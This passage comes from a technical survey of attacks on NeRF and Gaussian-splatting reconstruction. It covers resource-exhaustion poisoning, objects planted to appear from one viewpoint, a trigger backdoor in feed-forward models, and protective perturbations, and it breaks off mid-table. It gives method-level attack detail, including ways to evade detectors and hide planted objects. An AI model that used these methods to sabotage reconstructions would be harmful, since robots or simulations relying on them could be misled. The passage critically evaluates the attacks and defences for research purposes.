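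### An attacker who knows about the defence

Li and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which means one designed with the defence in mind. It maximizes

TV(V′) + β·I(V; V′)

where I is the mutual information between the clean photographs V and the poisoned ones V′, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. The second term rewards poisoned photographs that stay close to the originals, in the hope that the detector will miss them. With β set to 1, 5 and 20, RemedyGS kept "chair" at about 0.49 million Gaussians, the same as with clean photographs. Without the defence, the attack raised the number to between 0.90 and 0.93 million.

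This is a weak test. It covers only two synthetic objects, and the reconstruction of the other one, "ficus", hardly grew even without the defence, from 0.27 to at most 0.30 million Gaussians. The attack also doesn't use the detector or the purifier. Both are neural networks, so an attacker with their weights could compute gradients through them to search for photographs that the detector classifies as clean or that are still rough after purification.

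An attacker might also evade the detector more simply, by roughening only part of each photograph. On Mip-NeRF360, the detector examined one random crop covering about 30% of each photograph, so it could miss the roughened part. Partial roughening would do less damage, and checking several crops would be an easy fix.

### Filtering out fine detail

Two defences from early 2026 rely on the added roughness being mostly fine detail. Before training, DefenseSplat applies a wavelet transform, which separates each photograph into coarse and fine detail while keeping track of where each detail lies, and then suppresses the fine part. On the attacked Mip-NeRF360 scenes, this reduced the number of Gaussians from 5.91 million to 2.24 million and training time from 61 to 34 minutes. PSNR rose from 25.18 to 27.32 dB.

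That is a gain of 2.1 dB, compared with 1.7 dB for the ordinary smoothing that Li and colleagues tested on the same dataset. The experiments used different setups, so it is uncertain whether wavelets work better than smoothing.

Qiao and colleagues also tested Compact GS, a method that learns to discard unnecessary Gaussians. Under attack, it halved the number of Gaussians, but peak memory stayed at about 21,000 MB, probably because the scene had already grown large before the method discarded enough of them. A defence against crashes has to keep their number low throughout training.

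Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, remove suspicious Gaussians during training. Their method gives each Gaussian the weight

W = (1 − exp(−2π²t²σ²))²

where σ is the Gaussian's width along its thinnest axis and t is a fixed frequency, set to 8. A Gaussian with a width of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a width of 0.05 gets 0.92. The method multiplies this weight by the number of times that camera rays hit the Gaussian. Every 100 iterations it deletes the 3% to 5% of Gaussians with the lowest scores. A second component penalizes renderings whose fine detail runs mostly in a few directions, which Chen and colleagues found to be typical of poisoned images.

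This reduced the average number of Gaussians on the attacked Mip-NeRF360 scenes from 7.05 million to 1.88 million and memory from 24,445 to 11,491 MB. Image quality recovered less than with RemedyGS. The "Bonsai" scene rose from 27.14 to 29.07 dB, whereas RemedyGS raised it from 27.00 to 31.32 dB. However, the method doesn't need a million training images.

Flat surfaces and sharp edges also need thin Gaussians, so thin Gaussians are not always a sign of an attack. On clean photographs of the same nine scenes, the defence removed 70% of the Gaussians, leaving an average of 0.95 million. With the defence, a poisoned scene still has about twice as many Gaussians as a clean one, close to the ratio of 2.2 without it. The defence limits the damage mainly by reducing the number of Gaussians in every scene. It does more to reduce the attack's relative effect on memory, from a 95% increase to 32%.

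## Planting objects that appear only from a chosen viewpoint or on a trigger

An attacker may want to put a false object into a scene without ruining the rest of it. A road sign might change when seen from one point on a road, for example, while every other view stays correct. In IPA-NeRF, Jiang and colleagues write this goal as

minimize ‖R(v′) − B‖², subject to Σ ‖R(v) − I(v)‖² ≤ ξ, with the sum over all other views v

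The attacker chooses a viewpoint v′ and a false image B, and wants the rendering R(v) to match B at v′ and the correct image I(v) at other views, within a small tolerance ξ. Evaluating the attack requires two PSNR scores, one for how closely the chosen view matches B and one for how well the other views match the real scene. The attacker wants both to be high.

### Where a scene can hide something

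Multi-view consistency should rule out such an object, but attackers can use view-dependent colour or space that the other cameras don't see.

3DGS computes the view-dependent colour of each Gaussian as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, which are smooth wave patterns over all viewing directions. Patterns up to degree ℓ need (ℓ + 1)² weights per colour channel, or 16 at the standard degree of 3. An attacker can choose these weights, but the colour still changes gradually with direction. Gao and colleagues estimate that confining a colour to a cone of width β requires a degree of at least 180°/β. Degree 3 therefore cannot confine a colour to a cone narrower than about 60°, and a 15° cone would need at least degree 12.

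Objects planted in unobserved space can be visible from a much narrower range of viewpoints. In the earlier example, the two cameras are one metre apart, with a focal length of 500 pixels and images 640 pixels wide. A planted point straight ahead of camera A looks the same in A's image at any distance in front of the wall, provided it has the right size. In camera B, a point at depth Z falls in column 320 − 500/Z, which is outside the image when Z is less than about 1.6 metres. An object one metre in front of A therefore appears only in A's image. A pillar between B and the object would also hide it from B.

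### A car that looks like a road from above

Hull and colleagues used view-dependent colour in their CLOAK attack. They rendered a car from 210 positions on a hemisphere. The car had its normal paint in 110 images, a road texture in 80 from overhead, and a stop-sign texture in 20 from directly behind. They then fitted an ordinary 3DGS scene to all 210 images. The object detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views but missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. Hull and colleagues don't report how often YOLOv8 finds the unaltered car from overhead, so the unusual angle may explain some of these misses.

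CLOAK can succeed by altering only the training images because the altered images are consistent with one another. If the cameras were evenly spread, the 80 overhead views cover everything within about 52° of vertical, and smooth colour functions can reproduce a change over a range that wide.

*ComplicitSplat* describes how to plant an object that appears only from chosen directions, using just a downloaded scene file. The attacker renders the scene from those directions, edits the renderings with an image-generation model and fine-tunes the Gaussians on the results. The loss also compares views from other directions with the original scene, especially near the edge of the chosen range. Without that second term, the false appearance was just as strong within the range but spread beyond it.

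The attack kept 93.9% of its effect on object detectors against one defence, DefenseSplat (the wavelet filter by Qiao and colleagues), and 97.5% against another, DEGauss. The researchers reimplemented both defences because neither had public code. DefenseSplat's poor result is unsurprising, because it suppresses fine detail and a car painted to look like a road differs from the original mostly in coarse colour.

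### One viewpoint in a NeRF

Restricting a false image to a single viewpoint is harder. Like Poison-splat, IPA-NeRF is a bi-level optimization, with the victim's fitting nested inside the attacker's search for photographs. The attack alternates between the two:

1. Copy the current NeRF.
2. Train the copy for 10 steps to show B from v′.
3. Render the training views from the copy, and clip every colour value to within 32/255 of the original photograph.
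4. Train the victim's NeRF on these altered photographs for 200 steps, leaving out the view from v′. Then return to step 1.

This loop runs 1,000 times. The victim's NeRF learns the false image only from small changes to the other photographs, without training on B. These changes reinforce one another because they all come from the same copy.

The false image also affects neighbouring views. To limit this, step 2 trains the copy to match a clean NeRF from 16 nearby views, eight at 13° from v′ and eight at 15°. On the "lego" scene, this raised the PSNR of ordinary test views from 26.29 to 28.08 dB, while the match with B fell only from 25.88 to 25.24 dB. When Jiang and colleagues constrained a single angle, quality was best at that angle and fell fastest towards v′.

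Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on eight synthetic objects, using a picture of the Earth and one called "Starry" as false images that look nothing like the objects. The view from v′ matched the Earth at 25.08 dB and "Starry" at 19.27 dB. With the Earth, the average for test views was 26.89 dB, compared with 29.79 dB for a clean NeRF, which is nearly twice the squared error, although they say that the attack doesn't affect other views. The nearby views at 13° and 15° were worse, at 22.37 dB.

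On "lego", halving the large 32/255 budget to 16/255 left the false image just as accurate, and the test views scored 29.65 dB.

Jiang and colleagues also attacked two faster NeRF variants, Nerfacto and Instant-NGP, but show those results only as pictures. *StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested their attack, IPA-NeRF, on both variants using the real scenes of Mip-NeRF360, and scored only the pixels that the false object should cover. IPA-NeRF reached 16.00 dB on Nerfacto and 17.60 dB on Instant-NGP, compared with 13.21 dB for an unattacked 3DGS scene, which doesn't contain the object. These scores suggest a faint object at best, but they may understate the attack because Ke and colleagues ran it for half as many iterations as Jiang and colleagues had.

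### Why 3DGS removes the false object

When Ke and colleagues adapted IPA-NeRF to 3DGS, the false object scored 13.23 dB, almost the same as with no attack. Pasting the object into the photograph from v′ and training normally gave 13.22 dB.

When a patch of wall is altered in only one of many photographs, fitting the scene averages out the change, and the patch renders in nearly its true colour. In Gaussian splatting, degree-3 spherical harmonics vary too smoothly with viewing angle to give the wall a different colour for that one camera. If training creates a false Gaussian in front of the wall, training on the other photographs that show this location lowers its opacity, and the program eventually deletes it. A NeRF computes colour with a network whose output can change over a smaller angle, which probably explains part of the difference between the two methods.

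A planted object can survive this process if the other cameras don't see it.

### Placing the object out of sight

StealthAttack adds false Gaussians to the starting point cloud before training:

1. Fit a clean 3DGS scene, divide the space around it into small cubes and add up the opacities of the Gaussians in each cube.
2. Smooth these sums into a density for every point in space.
3. For each pixel of the false object, send a ray from the target camera and find the point of lowest density, between a distance of 0.3 and the first real surface.
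4. Place a Gaussian there with the colour of that pixel.

The smoothing in step 2 is called kernel density estimation:

f(x) = (1/N) Σₛ K(x − cₛ) ρₛ

Here x is a point in space, N is the number of cubes, cₛ and ρₛ are the centre and summed opacity of cube s, and K is a bell curve that gives nearby cubes more weight.

This density is only a rough guide to what other cameras can see. In the two-camera example, the space between camera A and the wall is empty, so the density is low both at one metre, where B can't see the object, and at three metres, where it can. Varying the width of the bell curve by a factor of 100 changed the object's score by only 0.15 dB. Ke and colleagues don't compare their method with a simpler one, such as placing every point close to the camera, so it is unclear how much the density estimate helps.

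The attack also adds random noise to every training photograph except the one from v′. The strength of the noise falls linearly during training:

σₜ = σ₀ (1 − t/T)

where t is the current iteration, T is the total number and σ₀ is 100. Because each photograph gets different noise, the photographs agree less with one another early on, when they would otherwise remove the false object. The noise then fades so that the rest of the scene can recover.

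Ke and colleagues tested the parts of the attack on seven Mip-NeRF360 scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the object scored above 25 dB and the other views lost no more than 3 dB.

| What the attacker changes | False object | Other views | Successful scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph from v′ | 13.22 dB | 29.46 dB | 0 of 7 |
| That photograph and the starting points | 26.01 dB | 29.40 dB | 6 of 7 |
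| That photograph and the noise | 13.31 dB | 27.79 dB | 0 of 7 |
| All three | 27.04 dB | 27.76 dB | 7 of 7 |

The starting points account for nearly all of the attack's success. With them alone, the attack succeeds in six scenes and hardly affects the other views. Adding the noise makes it succeed in one more scene but lowers the quality of the other views by 1.6 dB. The noise also leaves the scene with 88% fewer Gaussians than normal, which a user who knows the usual size of such scenes might notice.

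The full attack was less effective on Tanks and Temples. The object averaged 21.33 dB, and the other views fell from 30.60 to 27.58 dB. Across 36 scenes from three datasets, the attack succeeded in 23 to 30, depending on how strictly Ke and colleagues defined success.

Scenes with many overlapping photographs are harder to attack. On a dataset with irregular camera paths, the object scored 29.94 dB at the least-covered viewpoints, 26.66 dB at typical ones and 17.53 dB at the best-covered ones, where IPA-NeRF on Instant-NGP did slightly better, with 17.95 dB. Taking more photographs from varied positions is therefore a simple protection for people who capture their own scenes, although Ke and colleagues don't test it as a defence.

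### Growing the object during training

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GaussTrap*, give the attacker control of the whole training run. They released the first version of this attack in April 2025. The victim downloads the finished scene, so the attacker can train it in any way they like. Training repeats three stages 2,500 times:

- **Injection:** 25 iterations on the false image alone. The large errors at v′ trigger densification, which adds Gaussians that can reproduce the false image.
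- **Stabilization:** 5 iterations on views a few degrees from v′, using renderings of a clean scene as references. This removes artifacts such as dark floating clouds from nearby views.
- **Restoration:** further iterations on the original photographs, to repair the rest of the scene. The paper gives their number as 5 in one place and 25 in another.

Hong and colleagues tested GaussTrap with the same objects and false images that Jiang and colleagues used. The table compares Hong and colleagues' scores for three attacks on 3DGS with Jiang and colleagues' scores for the original NeRF.

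| Attack | Earth, from v′ | Earth, other views | "Starry", from v′ | "Starry", other views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA-NeRF on the original NeRF | 25.08 dB | 26.89 dB | 19.27 dB | 26.10 dB |
| IPA-NeRF adapted to 3DGS | 14.08 dB | 24.30 dB | 5.34 dB | 24.83 dB |
| StealthAttack | 17.77 dB | 17.73 dB | 28.68 dB | 17.70 dB |
| GaussTrap | 40.85 dB | 27.98 dB | 36.23 dB | 27.80 dB |

GaussTrap reproduces the false image almost perfectly. Its effect on the other views is harder to judge because Hong and colleagues give no clean scores for comparison. Li and colleagues measured 33.87 dB for clean 3DGS on synthetic objects, so GaussTrap may degrade the other views by about 6 dB, a visible loss even though the attack is meant to go unnoticed.

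StealthAttack's low scores for other views may partly come from converting the synthetic scenes to a format its code could read. On Mip-NeRF360, the two attacks were much closer. GaussTrap scored 37.74 dB from v′ and 25.96 dB elsewhere, compared with 30.62 and 25.66 dB for StealthAttack. These scores cover the whole image, including the parts the attacker didn't change, so they aren't comparable with Ke and colleagues' scores for the object's pixels.

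The evidence for how GaussTrap works is mixed. Hong and colleagues argue that densification creates a dense cloud of tiny Gaussians that stores the false image. The attack improved when they ran densification for longer, which supports this explanation. But removing the densest 5% of Gaussian clusters left the false image at 35.91 dB, which is surprising if a dense cloud stores it. The poisoned scene also had fewer Gaussians than the clean one, about 727,000 instead of 973,000. Counting the Gaussians visible from v′ before and after the attack would test the explanation more directly.

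### How close the camera has to be

The false image doesn't vanish as soon as the camera moves. Hong and colleagues compared poisoned and clean Mip-NeRF360 scenes from slightly different angles:

| Angle from v′ | PSNR against the clean scene |
|---|---|
| 1° | 17.81 dB |
| 2° | 19.15 dB |
| 3° | 20.73 dB |
| 4° | 22.36 dB |

Ke and colleagues found that StealthAttack mainly affects views within 5° of the chosen viewpoint in the one scene they examined. At 4°, the rendering is still clearly wrong.

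A region this small is hard to find by accident. If a user looks at an object from a random direction on a hemisphere, the chance of being within 5° of v′ is about 0.4%. The attack is therefore more dangerous when the attacker can predict the camera's path, as in a driving simulation along a fixed road. Someone who checks only a few views will probably miss the planted object. Rendering views from 1,000 random directions would find the region about 98% of the time, if the camera is at roughly the right distance. 3DGS can render that many views quickly, but the user would still need a way to recognise that a view is wrong.

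### Attempts to remove it

Hong and colleagues tried to remove GaussTrap's false image by fine-tuning the scene on clean photographs for 1,000 iterations. The image remained visible, and the quality of the other views fell from 27.98 to 25.51 dB. Training on correct photographs shouldn't do this much damage, so the fine-tuning settings may have been unsuitable. Anyone who has the clean photographs can instead fit a new scene from scratch, which took about 17 minutes in their tests.

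Pruning doesn't need the photographs, but it didn't remove the false image, which still scored about 30.5 dB after 40% of the Gaussians were deleted by importance or visibility. The density filter didn't remove it either, and nearby views scored only 19.53 dB afterwards, compared with about 31 dB in the main results.

Editing a poisoned scene can accidentally expose the tampering. When Hong and colleagues deleted an object from one, severe artifacts appeared in views that had looked normal.

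### A trigger in the photographs

GhostSplat, Gao and colleagues' backdoor for feed-forward models, makes a false object appear from every viewpoint once the input photographs carry the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't need to hide the object from other cameras, and multi-view consistency helps the attack.

The trigger consists of faint stripes, about 8 pixels apart in one direction and 11 in the other, and changes each colour value by at most 0.03, or just under 8 steps out of 255. Gao and colleagues choose a point in 3D space in front of the first camera. For each training view, they compute where this point appears in the image and paint the false object there. They then fine-tune a public model on a mixture of examples:

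- Half have the trigger, and the correct answer includes the false object.
- 30% have a different pattern, and the correct answer is the real scene.
- 20% are clean.

Without the examples that have other patterns, the model might respond to any disturbance in the photographs.

The fine-tuned pixelSplat model showed the false object in 96% of 200 new scenes when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The object appeared in 97.3% of the new viewpoints tested and was on average less than 2 pixels from its intended position. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing barely affected the attack. The original model never produced the object, so the trigger pattern alone doesn't make it appear.

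The attack succeeded less often on the other models, at 75% for MVSplat and 79% for DepthSplat, in tests of about 40 scenes each. It also fails more often when the two input cameras are far apart. The average angle between them was 21° in the failures and 7° in the successes.

In other versions, the trigger recoloured a surface or removed an object. Removal succeeded in all 20 test scenes and increased the depth there to a median of 13 times its true value. A robot that uses the depth map might then drive into an obstacle it no longer detects, but Gao and colleagues didn't test a robot or a planning system.

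Gao and colleagues explain the attack by how these models estimate depth. MVSplat compares features from the two photographs at 128 candidate depths and gives each depth a probability. They argue that the trigger raises the probability of the false object's depth, and they measured an increase from 1.5% to 8.2% in the combined probability of the five candidates nearest that depth. Those five would get 3.9% if all 128 were equally likely, so the effect is real but too small to show that the trigger controls the estimate.

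They also tried to plant an object that appears in only one of two training views. Every attempt failed, whereas every attempt to plant an otherwise identical object in both views succeeded. The two viewing directions differed by only about 0.2°, far too little for low-degree spherical harmonics to separate them, so the result is weak evidence about whether someone could plant such an object in a model trained on widely spaced views.

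Gao and colleagues tested several defences on pixelSplat:

| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Loss of clean PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the median of five views | 98% | Not reported |
| Filtering out the trigger's stripe frequencies | 0%, or 90% if the attacker shifts the pattern | 5.9 dB |
| Pruning the network and fine-tuning it | About 90% | 11 dB |
| Fine-tuning on clean scenes, learning rate 0.0001 | 60–80% | None |
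| Fine-tuning on clean scenes, learning rate 0.0003 | 0% | None |

The median fails because every view contains the same false object, although it removed an object that Gao and colleagues had added to just one view. They also tried STRIP and Neural Cleanse, two methods for detecting backdoors in classifiers. STRIP only weakened the signal, and Neural Cleanse recovered the wrong pattern.

Fine-tuning with the higher learning rate removed the backdoor completely with no measured downside, which makes GhostSplat seem less persistent than GaussTrap. But fine-tuning requires clean training scenes and computing power, and many people download a pretrained model to avoid training one. Gao and colleagues tested this on only one poisoned model.

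### What each attacker has to control

The attacks with the most accurate results generally demand the most access:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | When the false content appears |
|---|---|---|
| CLOAK | A large share of the photographs, all altered consistently | Over a wide range of directions |
| IPA-NeRF | The photographs, with new versions throughout training | Near one viewpoint |
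| StealthAttack without noise | One photograph and the starting point cloud | Near one viewpoint |
| StealthAttack with noise | The same, plus the training program | Near one viewpoint |
| GaussTrap | The whole training run, and a victim who downloads the scene | Near one viewpoint |
| *ComplicitSplat* | A finished scene file that the victim then uses | Over a chosen range of directions |
| GhostSplat | The model's weights and the victim's input photographs | From all viewpoints, when the trigger is present |

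Of the attacks in this group, only CLOAK has been shown to work when the attacker supplies a single, fixed set of photographs. IPA-NeRF also changes only photographs, but its algorithm replaces them every 200 steps while the victim's NeRF is training, which someone uploading photographs to a reconstruction service can't do. Researchers could test whether IPA-NeRF works through an ordinary upload by fitting a new NeRF to the final set of altered photographs.

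StealthAttack needs more access than its description as data poisoning suggests. A service that runs structure-from-motion on uploaded photographs creates its own initial point cloud instead of reading one from the user. The attacker would have to get into the pipeline after that step or supply the victim with a dataset that already includes a point cloud. The second route is plausible because research datasets often include one. The fading noise is harder to deliver because its strength depends on the training iteration, so the attacker must change the training program.

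An attacker with that much control might as well train the scene and distribute it, as in GaussTrap. This route seems more realistic because people already share 3DGS scenes online, often without the original photographs. However, the attacker has to repeat the work for each scene, while one poisoned GhostSplat model can insert the object into any scene whose photographs contain the trigger.

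## Perturbations used to protect photographs and 3D scenes

Owners of photographs and 3D scenes can also use adversarial perturbations to protect their work. They alter it before publication so that anyone who reconstructs or edits it without permission gets a bad result. Here the adversary is the person running the reconstruction software, and the perturbation succeeds if it ruins the rendering.

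Protecting a photograph is harder than carrying out the attacks in earlier sections. Someone who poisons a reconstruction needs to succeed only once, but a protective perturbation has to keep working after the photograph is published, because the owner can't change the copies already online. Other people can compress, resize or clean those copies, try many models on them and wait for better models.

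### Warping the photographs

*Shielding the Unseen* (Wu, Feng and Huang, 2023) presents a method to stop strangers from building a NeRF of someone's surroundings from photographs posted online. The method moves pixels instead of changing their colours. Each pixel at (u, v) in the published photograph takes its colour from (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the method blends the four nearest ones.

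The objective is nested, like that of Poison-splat:

maximize Σᵣ ‖Ĉ(r; Θ*) − C(r)‖, with |Δu| and |Δv| at most ρ

Θ* is the NeRF fitted to the warped photographs, Ĉ(r; Θ*) is the colour it renders for ray r, and C(r) is that ray's colour in the original photograph. The method trains TensoRF, a fast NeRF variant, on the warped photographs for 10 steps, updates the warp once, and repeats this 2,500 times. The main tests use a budget ρ of 10, apparently in pixels. Protecting one scene takes about six hours on one graphics card.

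Fitting a scene averages out colour perturbations that differ between photographs, but it makes a warp more harmful. Suppose a wall has an edge between a dark area (brightness 0.1) and a bright one (0.9). If half the photographs show the edge three pixels too far left and half show it three pixels too far right, their colours differ by 0.8 in the strip between the two positions. The fitted colour there is about 0.5, so the sharp edge becomes a blur.

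Wu and colleagues tested the warped photographs on three models, using the eight LLFF scenes:

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensoRF | 26.73 to 19.99 dB | 0.839 to 0.539 | 0.204 to 0.526 |
| Original NeRF | 26.50 to 16.39 dB | 0.811 to 0.389 | 0.250 to 0.661 |
| IBRNet, fine-tuned on each scene | 26.73 to 20.48 dB | 0.851 to 0.577 | 0.175 to 0.444 |

The warp therefore transfers to two models it wasn't computed on. On a larger set of 21 scenes, TensoRF lost only 3.6 dB, falling from 22.20 to 18.65 dB.

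These scores may overstate the damage. Wu and colleagues avoided colour perturbations partly because changing the colours lowers the scores even if the NeRF has learned the scene correctly. Warps can also lower them misleadingly, since a sharp rendering that is a few pixels out of place scores badly on PSNR and SSIM. The published renderings are better evidence, and they are visibly blurred, especially near the edges.

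Wu and colleagues call the warp imperceptible, but they support this only with example pictures and report no score for the altered photographs. A smaller warp would be safer for the owner and still cause most of the damage. On the "flower" scene, a budget of 2 caused 71% of the PSNR loss and 82% of the LPIPS increase that a budget of 10 did.

It is also unclear how much privacy a blurred rendering protects. A NeRF of the "room" scene at 21.64 dB may still show where the furniture is, and the published photographs remain sharp.

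### Giving one photograph false geometry

Geometry Cloak, by Song and colleagues, protects a single photograph from Triplane Gaussian Splatting (TGS). TGS predicts a point cloud from the photograph, then uses each point's position to look up the features that determine its Gaussian. Moving the points therefore corrupts all the later steps.

The owner picks a letter or digit and searches for the perturbation δ that solves

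minimize CD(Projθ(P(I + δ)), W), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

P(I + δ) is the point cloud that TGS predicts from the altered photograph, Projθ projects that cloud onto a plane viewed from direction θ, W is the letter drawn in points, and CD is the Chamfer distance. The search takes 100 PGD steps, changes only the pixels that show the object, and finishes within 50 seconds.

Song and colleagues tested budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on 1,980 images from two datasets. The scores below, for one of the datasets, compare each reconstruction with the one from the unaltered photograph:

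| Perturbation | PSNR at 2/255 | PSNR at 8/255 | Chamfer distance at 2/255 | Chamfer distance at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.35 dB | 20.34 dB | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Attack on image features | 19.32 dB | 19.17 dB | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Attack on the point cloud, no letter | 11.69 dB | 11.44 dB | 237.7 | 273.3 |
| Attack on the point cloud, with a letter | 12.47 dB | 12.44 dB | 337.0 | 348.4 |

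Attacking the point cloud works far better than attacking the image features, and a perturbation limit of 2/255 is enough. The change is barely visible, because a photograph whose pixel values change by at most 2/255 has a PSNR of at least 42 dB relative to the original.

The method also worked on LGM, another model that produces Gaussians. In three scenes, it lowered PSNR to between 14 and 15 dB, compared with 28 to 31 dB for random noise. Song and colleagues computed new perturbations for LGM, so this doesn't show that a cloak made for TGS transfers. The perturbations were also larger. In two of the scenes, the altered images had a PSNR below 30 dB against the originals, which is impossible within a budget of 8/255.

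The letter is meant to help the owner prove that someone used the photograph. This works only if that person publishes the broken model, but most people would probably discard an object that looks like a letter from one side.

### Why protecting each view separately fails

*AdLift* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) protects a finished 3DGS scene from editing. Programs such as InstructPix2Pix edit an image according to a written instruction, for example "Turn him into a vampire". Editors for 3DGS scenes render many views, edit them with such a program and refit the Gaussians to the results.

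Researchers could already protect single images from these programs. An encoder compresses the image into a short code, which a diffusion model then edits. A small perturbation to the image can push the code far from its normal value, so the diffusion model edits a corrupted description of the image.

Huang and colleagues tested the obvious way to protect a scene, which is to perturb each training photograph in this manner and then fit the Gaussians to the altered photographs. They found that the perturbations conflict. The same patch of skin may become lighter in one view and darker in the next, and fitting averages out the difference, as in the NeRFail experiments. The remaining noise has much less effect on the encoder.

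A perturbation against editing must appear in the finished renderings, including views from cameras the owner never used, so it must be consistent across views. Wu and colleagues' warp doesn't need this consistency because it only has to spoil the fit.

### Putting the perturbation in the Gaussians

AdLift copies the scene's Gaussians, keeps the originals fixed and trains the copies to carry the perturbation. It repeats these steps:

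1. Pick a training camera and render both the protected scene and the original.
2. Apply PGD to the protected rendering to push its code away from the original's, and keep every colour value within a budget η of the original rendering.
3. Train the copied Gaussians for a few steps to reproduce the resulting image, then move to another camera.

As in Poison-splat, the scene carries the perturbation from one camera to the next, which helps keep the views consistent.

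In its basic form, the attack in step 2 maximizes

‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖²

where E is the encoder, x the protected rendering and x₀ the original one. A targeted version instead moves the code towards that of a chosen pattern. Another version misleads SAM, a program that outlines objects, because some editors use it to find the region to change.

Huang and colleagues describe the perturbation as strictly bounded, but the bound applies to the image made in step 2. The Gaussians only approximate that image, and nothing limits how much the perturbation changes views rendered from positions between the training cameras.

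An alternative is to change the Gaussians directly and penalize visible differences. Huang and colleagues adapted GuardSplat, a watermarking method, to do this. On one face scene, the adapted method disrupted editing about as well as AdLift only when the renderings had degraded severely, to a PSNR of 7 dB.

### What the editing scores show

The main test used InstructPix2Pix on two faces, a bear statue, and a stone horse, with 25 instructions for each scene. The table gives averages for new viewpoints. In two of the AdLift rows, training started from the scene fitted to separately protected photographs, and these rows had the strongest results. "Similarity" compares edits of the protected and unprotected scenes, and "instruction" measures how well the edit follows the text. Lower values of both mean better protection. LPIPS compares the unedited renderings with real photographs to measure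 how visible the protection is.

| Protection | LPIPS | Similarity | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.882 | 0.190 |
| Random noise | 0.212 | 0.864 | 0.186 |
| Each view separately | 0.288 | 0.849 | 0.183 |
| AdLift, basic, without that start | 0.284 | 0.818 | 0.180 |
| AdLift, basic, with that start | 0.333 | 0.809 | 0.180 |
| AdLift, targeted, with that start | 0.224 | 0.830 | 0.176 |

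AdLift lowers the similarity score about twice as much as protecting each view separately, so making the perturbation consistent across views helps. But edits still follow the instruction almost as well as before. The basic version lowers the score by 5% and the targeted version by 8%, while random noise lowers it by 2%. In views from the training cameras, the basic version didn't lower the score at all for the bear and barely lowered it for the horse. The edits in the example pictures look unnatural, which may deter someone who wants a convincing fake but not someone who only wants to mock the person shown.

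The perturbation is probably visible too, since LPIPS rises from 0.132 to 0.333 with the strongest version. If the perturbation is unrelated to the scene's existing errors, the PSNR scores from the training cameras imply a typical change of 7 to 8 steps out of 255, so a strictly enforced η must be at least about that large.

AdLift worked best against editing a selected region of a 3DGS scene. With the version that misleads SAM, the instruction score of an editor called DGE fell from 0.132 to 0.043. The drop ranged from about a quarter for the horse to nearly complete for the bear. An adversary could avoid SAM by drawing the region by hand. When DGE edited whole scenes, its score fell only from 0.130 to 0.118.

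### Compression, cleaning and newer models

The three methods have undergone very different tests of durability:

| Test | *Shielding the Unseen* | Geometry Cloak | AdLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Not in the main text | Mostly lost at quality 60, partly kept at 90 | About four fifths of the effect remains |
| Resizing | Not in the main text | Mostly lost | Not tested |
| Purification | Not in the main text | Not tested | About half of the effect remains |
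| Other models | Works on two other NeRF models | New perturbations needed for LGM | Weaker on most other editors |

Geometry Cloak proved fragile in its own tests. The reconstruction from a protected image scored 11.05 dB without compression. JPEG compression at quality 60 weakened the protection, raising the score to 20.13 dB, and halving the resolution raised it to 19.12 dB. In the main test, random noise at 8/255 damaged the reconstruction about as much as the cloak did. Websites commonly shrink and compress uploaded photographs, so uploading a protected image might be enough to stop the cloak from working.

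Huang and colleagues tested AdLift on the two face scenes against JPEG compression and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it along with the perturbation. From new viewpoints, DiffPure left 60% of the drop in similarity on one face and 43% on the other. These figures may overstate the remaining protection, because cleaning itself changes an image slightly and they don't report the score for an unprotected rendering cleaned the same way.

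AdLift was also tested on three editors that were not used in its training. On one face, the similarity score fell by 0.098 for MagicBrush, a fine-tuned version of InstructPix2Pix, but by only 0.033 for SDEdit and 0.053 for an editor based on the larger model SDXL. All of these editors date from 2021 to 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well AdLift would work against the editors of 2026.

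The warp in *Shielding the Unseen* may survive compression and resizing better than the other two, because JPEG doesn't move edges back into place and shrinking a photograph shrinks the displacement and the scene together. For the same reason, Qiao and colleagues' filter for fine detail and Li and colleagues' purifier, which learned to remove added roughness, probably wouldn't undo the warp. A program that estimated a small correcting warp for each photograph while fitting the scene might undo it. Wu and colleagues didn't test 3DGS, which has since become a standard way to fit scenes.

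Nobody appears to have published an attack aimed at removing any of these three protections, but tools for related tasks exist. *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares four authors with AdLift, lists several diffusion-based purifiers for images. It also describes two methods, GSPure and GMEA, that strip watermarks and hidden messages from 3DGS scenes by deleting Gaussians that matter for decoding the message but contribute little to the picture.

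AdLift could be vulnerable to a similar attack. If the published file contains both the original Gaussians and the altered copies, an adversary who could separate them would recover the unprotected scene exactly. The owner could prevent this by merging the two sets or altering the originals as well.

A rival method, DEGauss, also protects 3DGS scenes from editing. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has not been tested against compression or purification. *GuardMarkGS* tested it with another program, GaussianEditor, and found that edits of the protected scene had a similarity of 0.927 to edits of the original. The score for matching the instruction fell by only 0.003, about 1%.

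## Defences and how far they have been tested

In 2023, Fu and colleagues defended generalizable NeRFs with adversarial training, which meant training the models on attacked photographs. Later defences mostly clean the photographs or limit the number of Gaussians, and researchers have tested few of them against attacks designed to get around them.

### Training on attacked photographs

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

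min over θ of [ max over δ of Σᵣ ‖Ĉ(r; I + δ, θ) − C(r)‖² ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where C(r) is the true colour of ray r. For each training scene, PGD first searches for the perturbation δ of the source views I that does the most damage. The training step then changes θ to reduce that damage. Fu and colleagues' printed formula has the model's own clean rendering in place of C(r). A model could solve that version by ignoring the photographs and always rendering the same grey image, so they presumably compared the renderings with real photographs as well.

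Their first test applied this to the pretraining of GNT, with a budget of 8/255 and a single PGD step per update. They then ran the NeRFool attack on four LLFF scenes (all scores are PSNR in dB):

| Scene | Ordinary pretraining, clean | Ordinary pretraining, attacked | Adversarial pretraining, clean | Adversarial pretraining, attacked |
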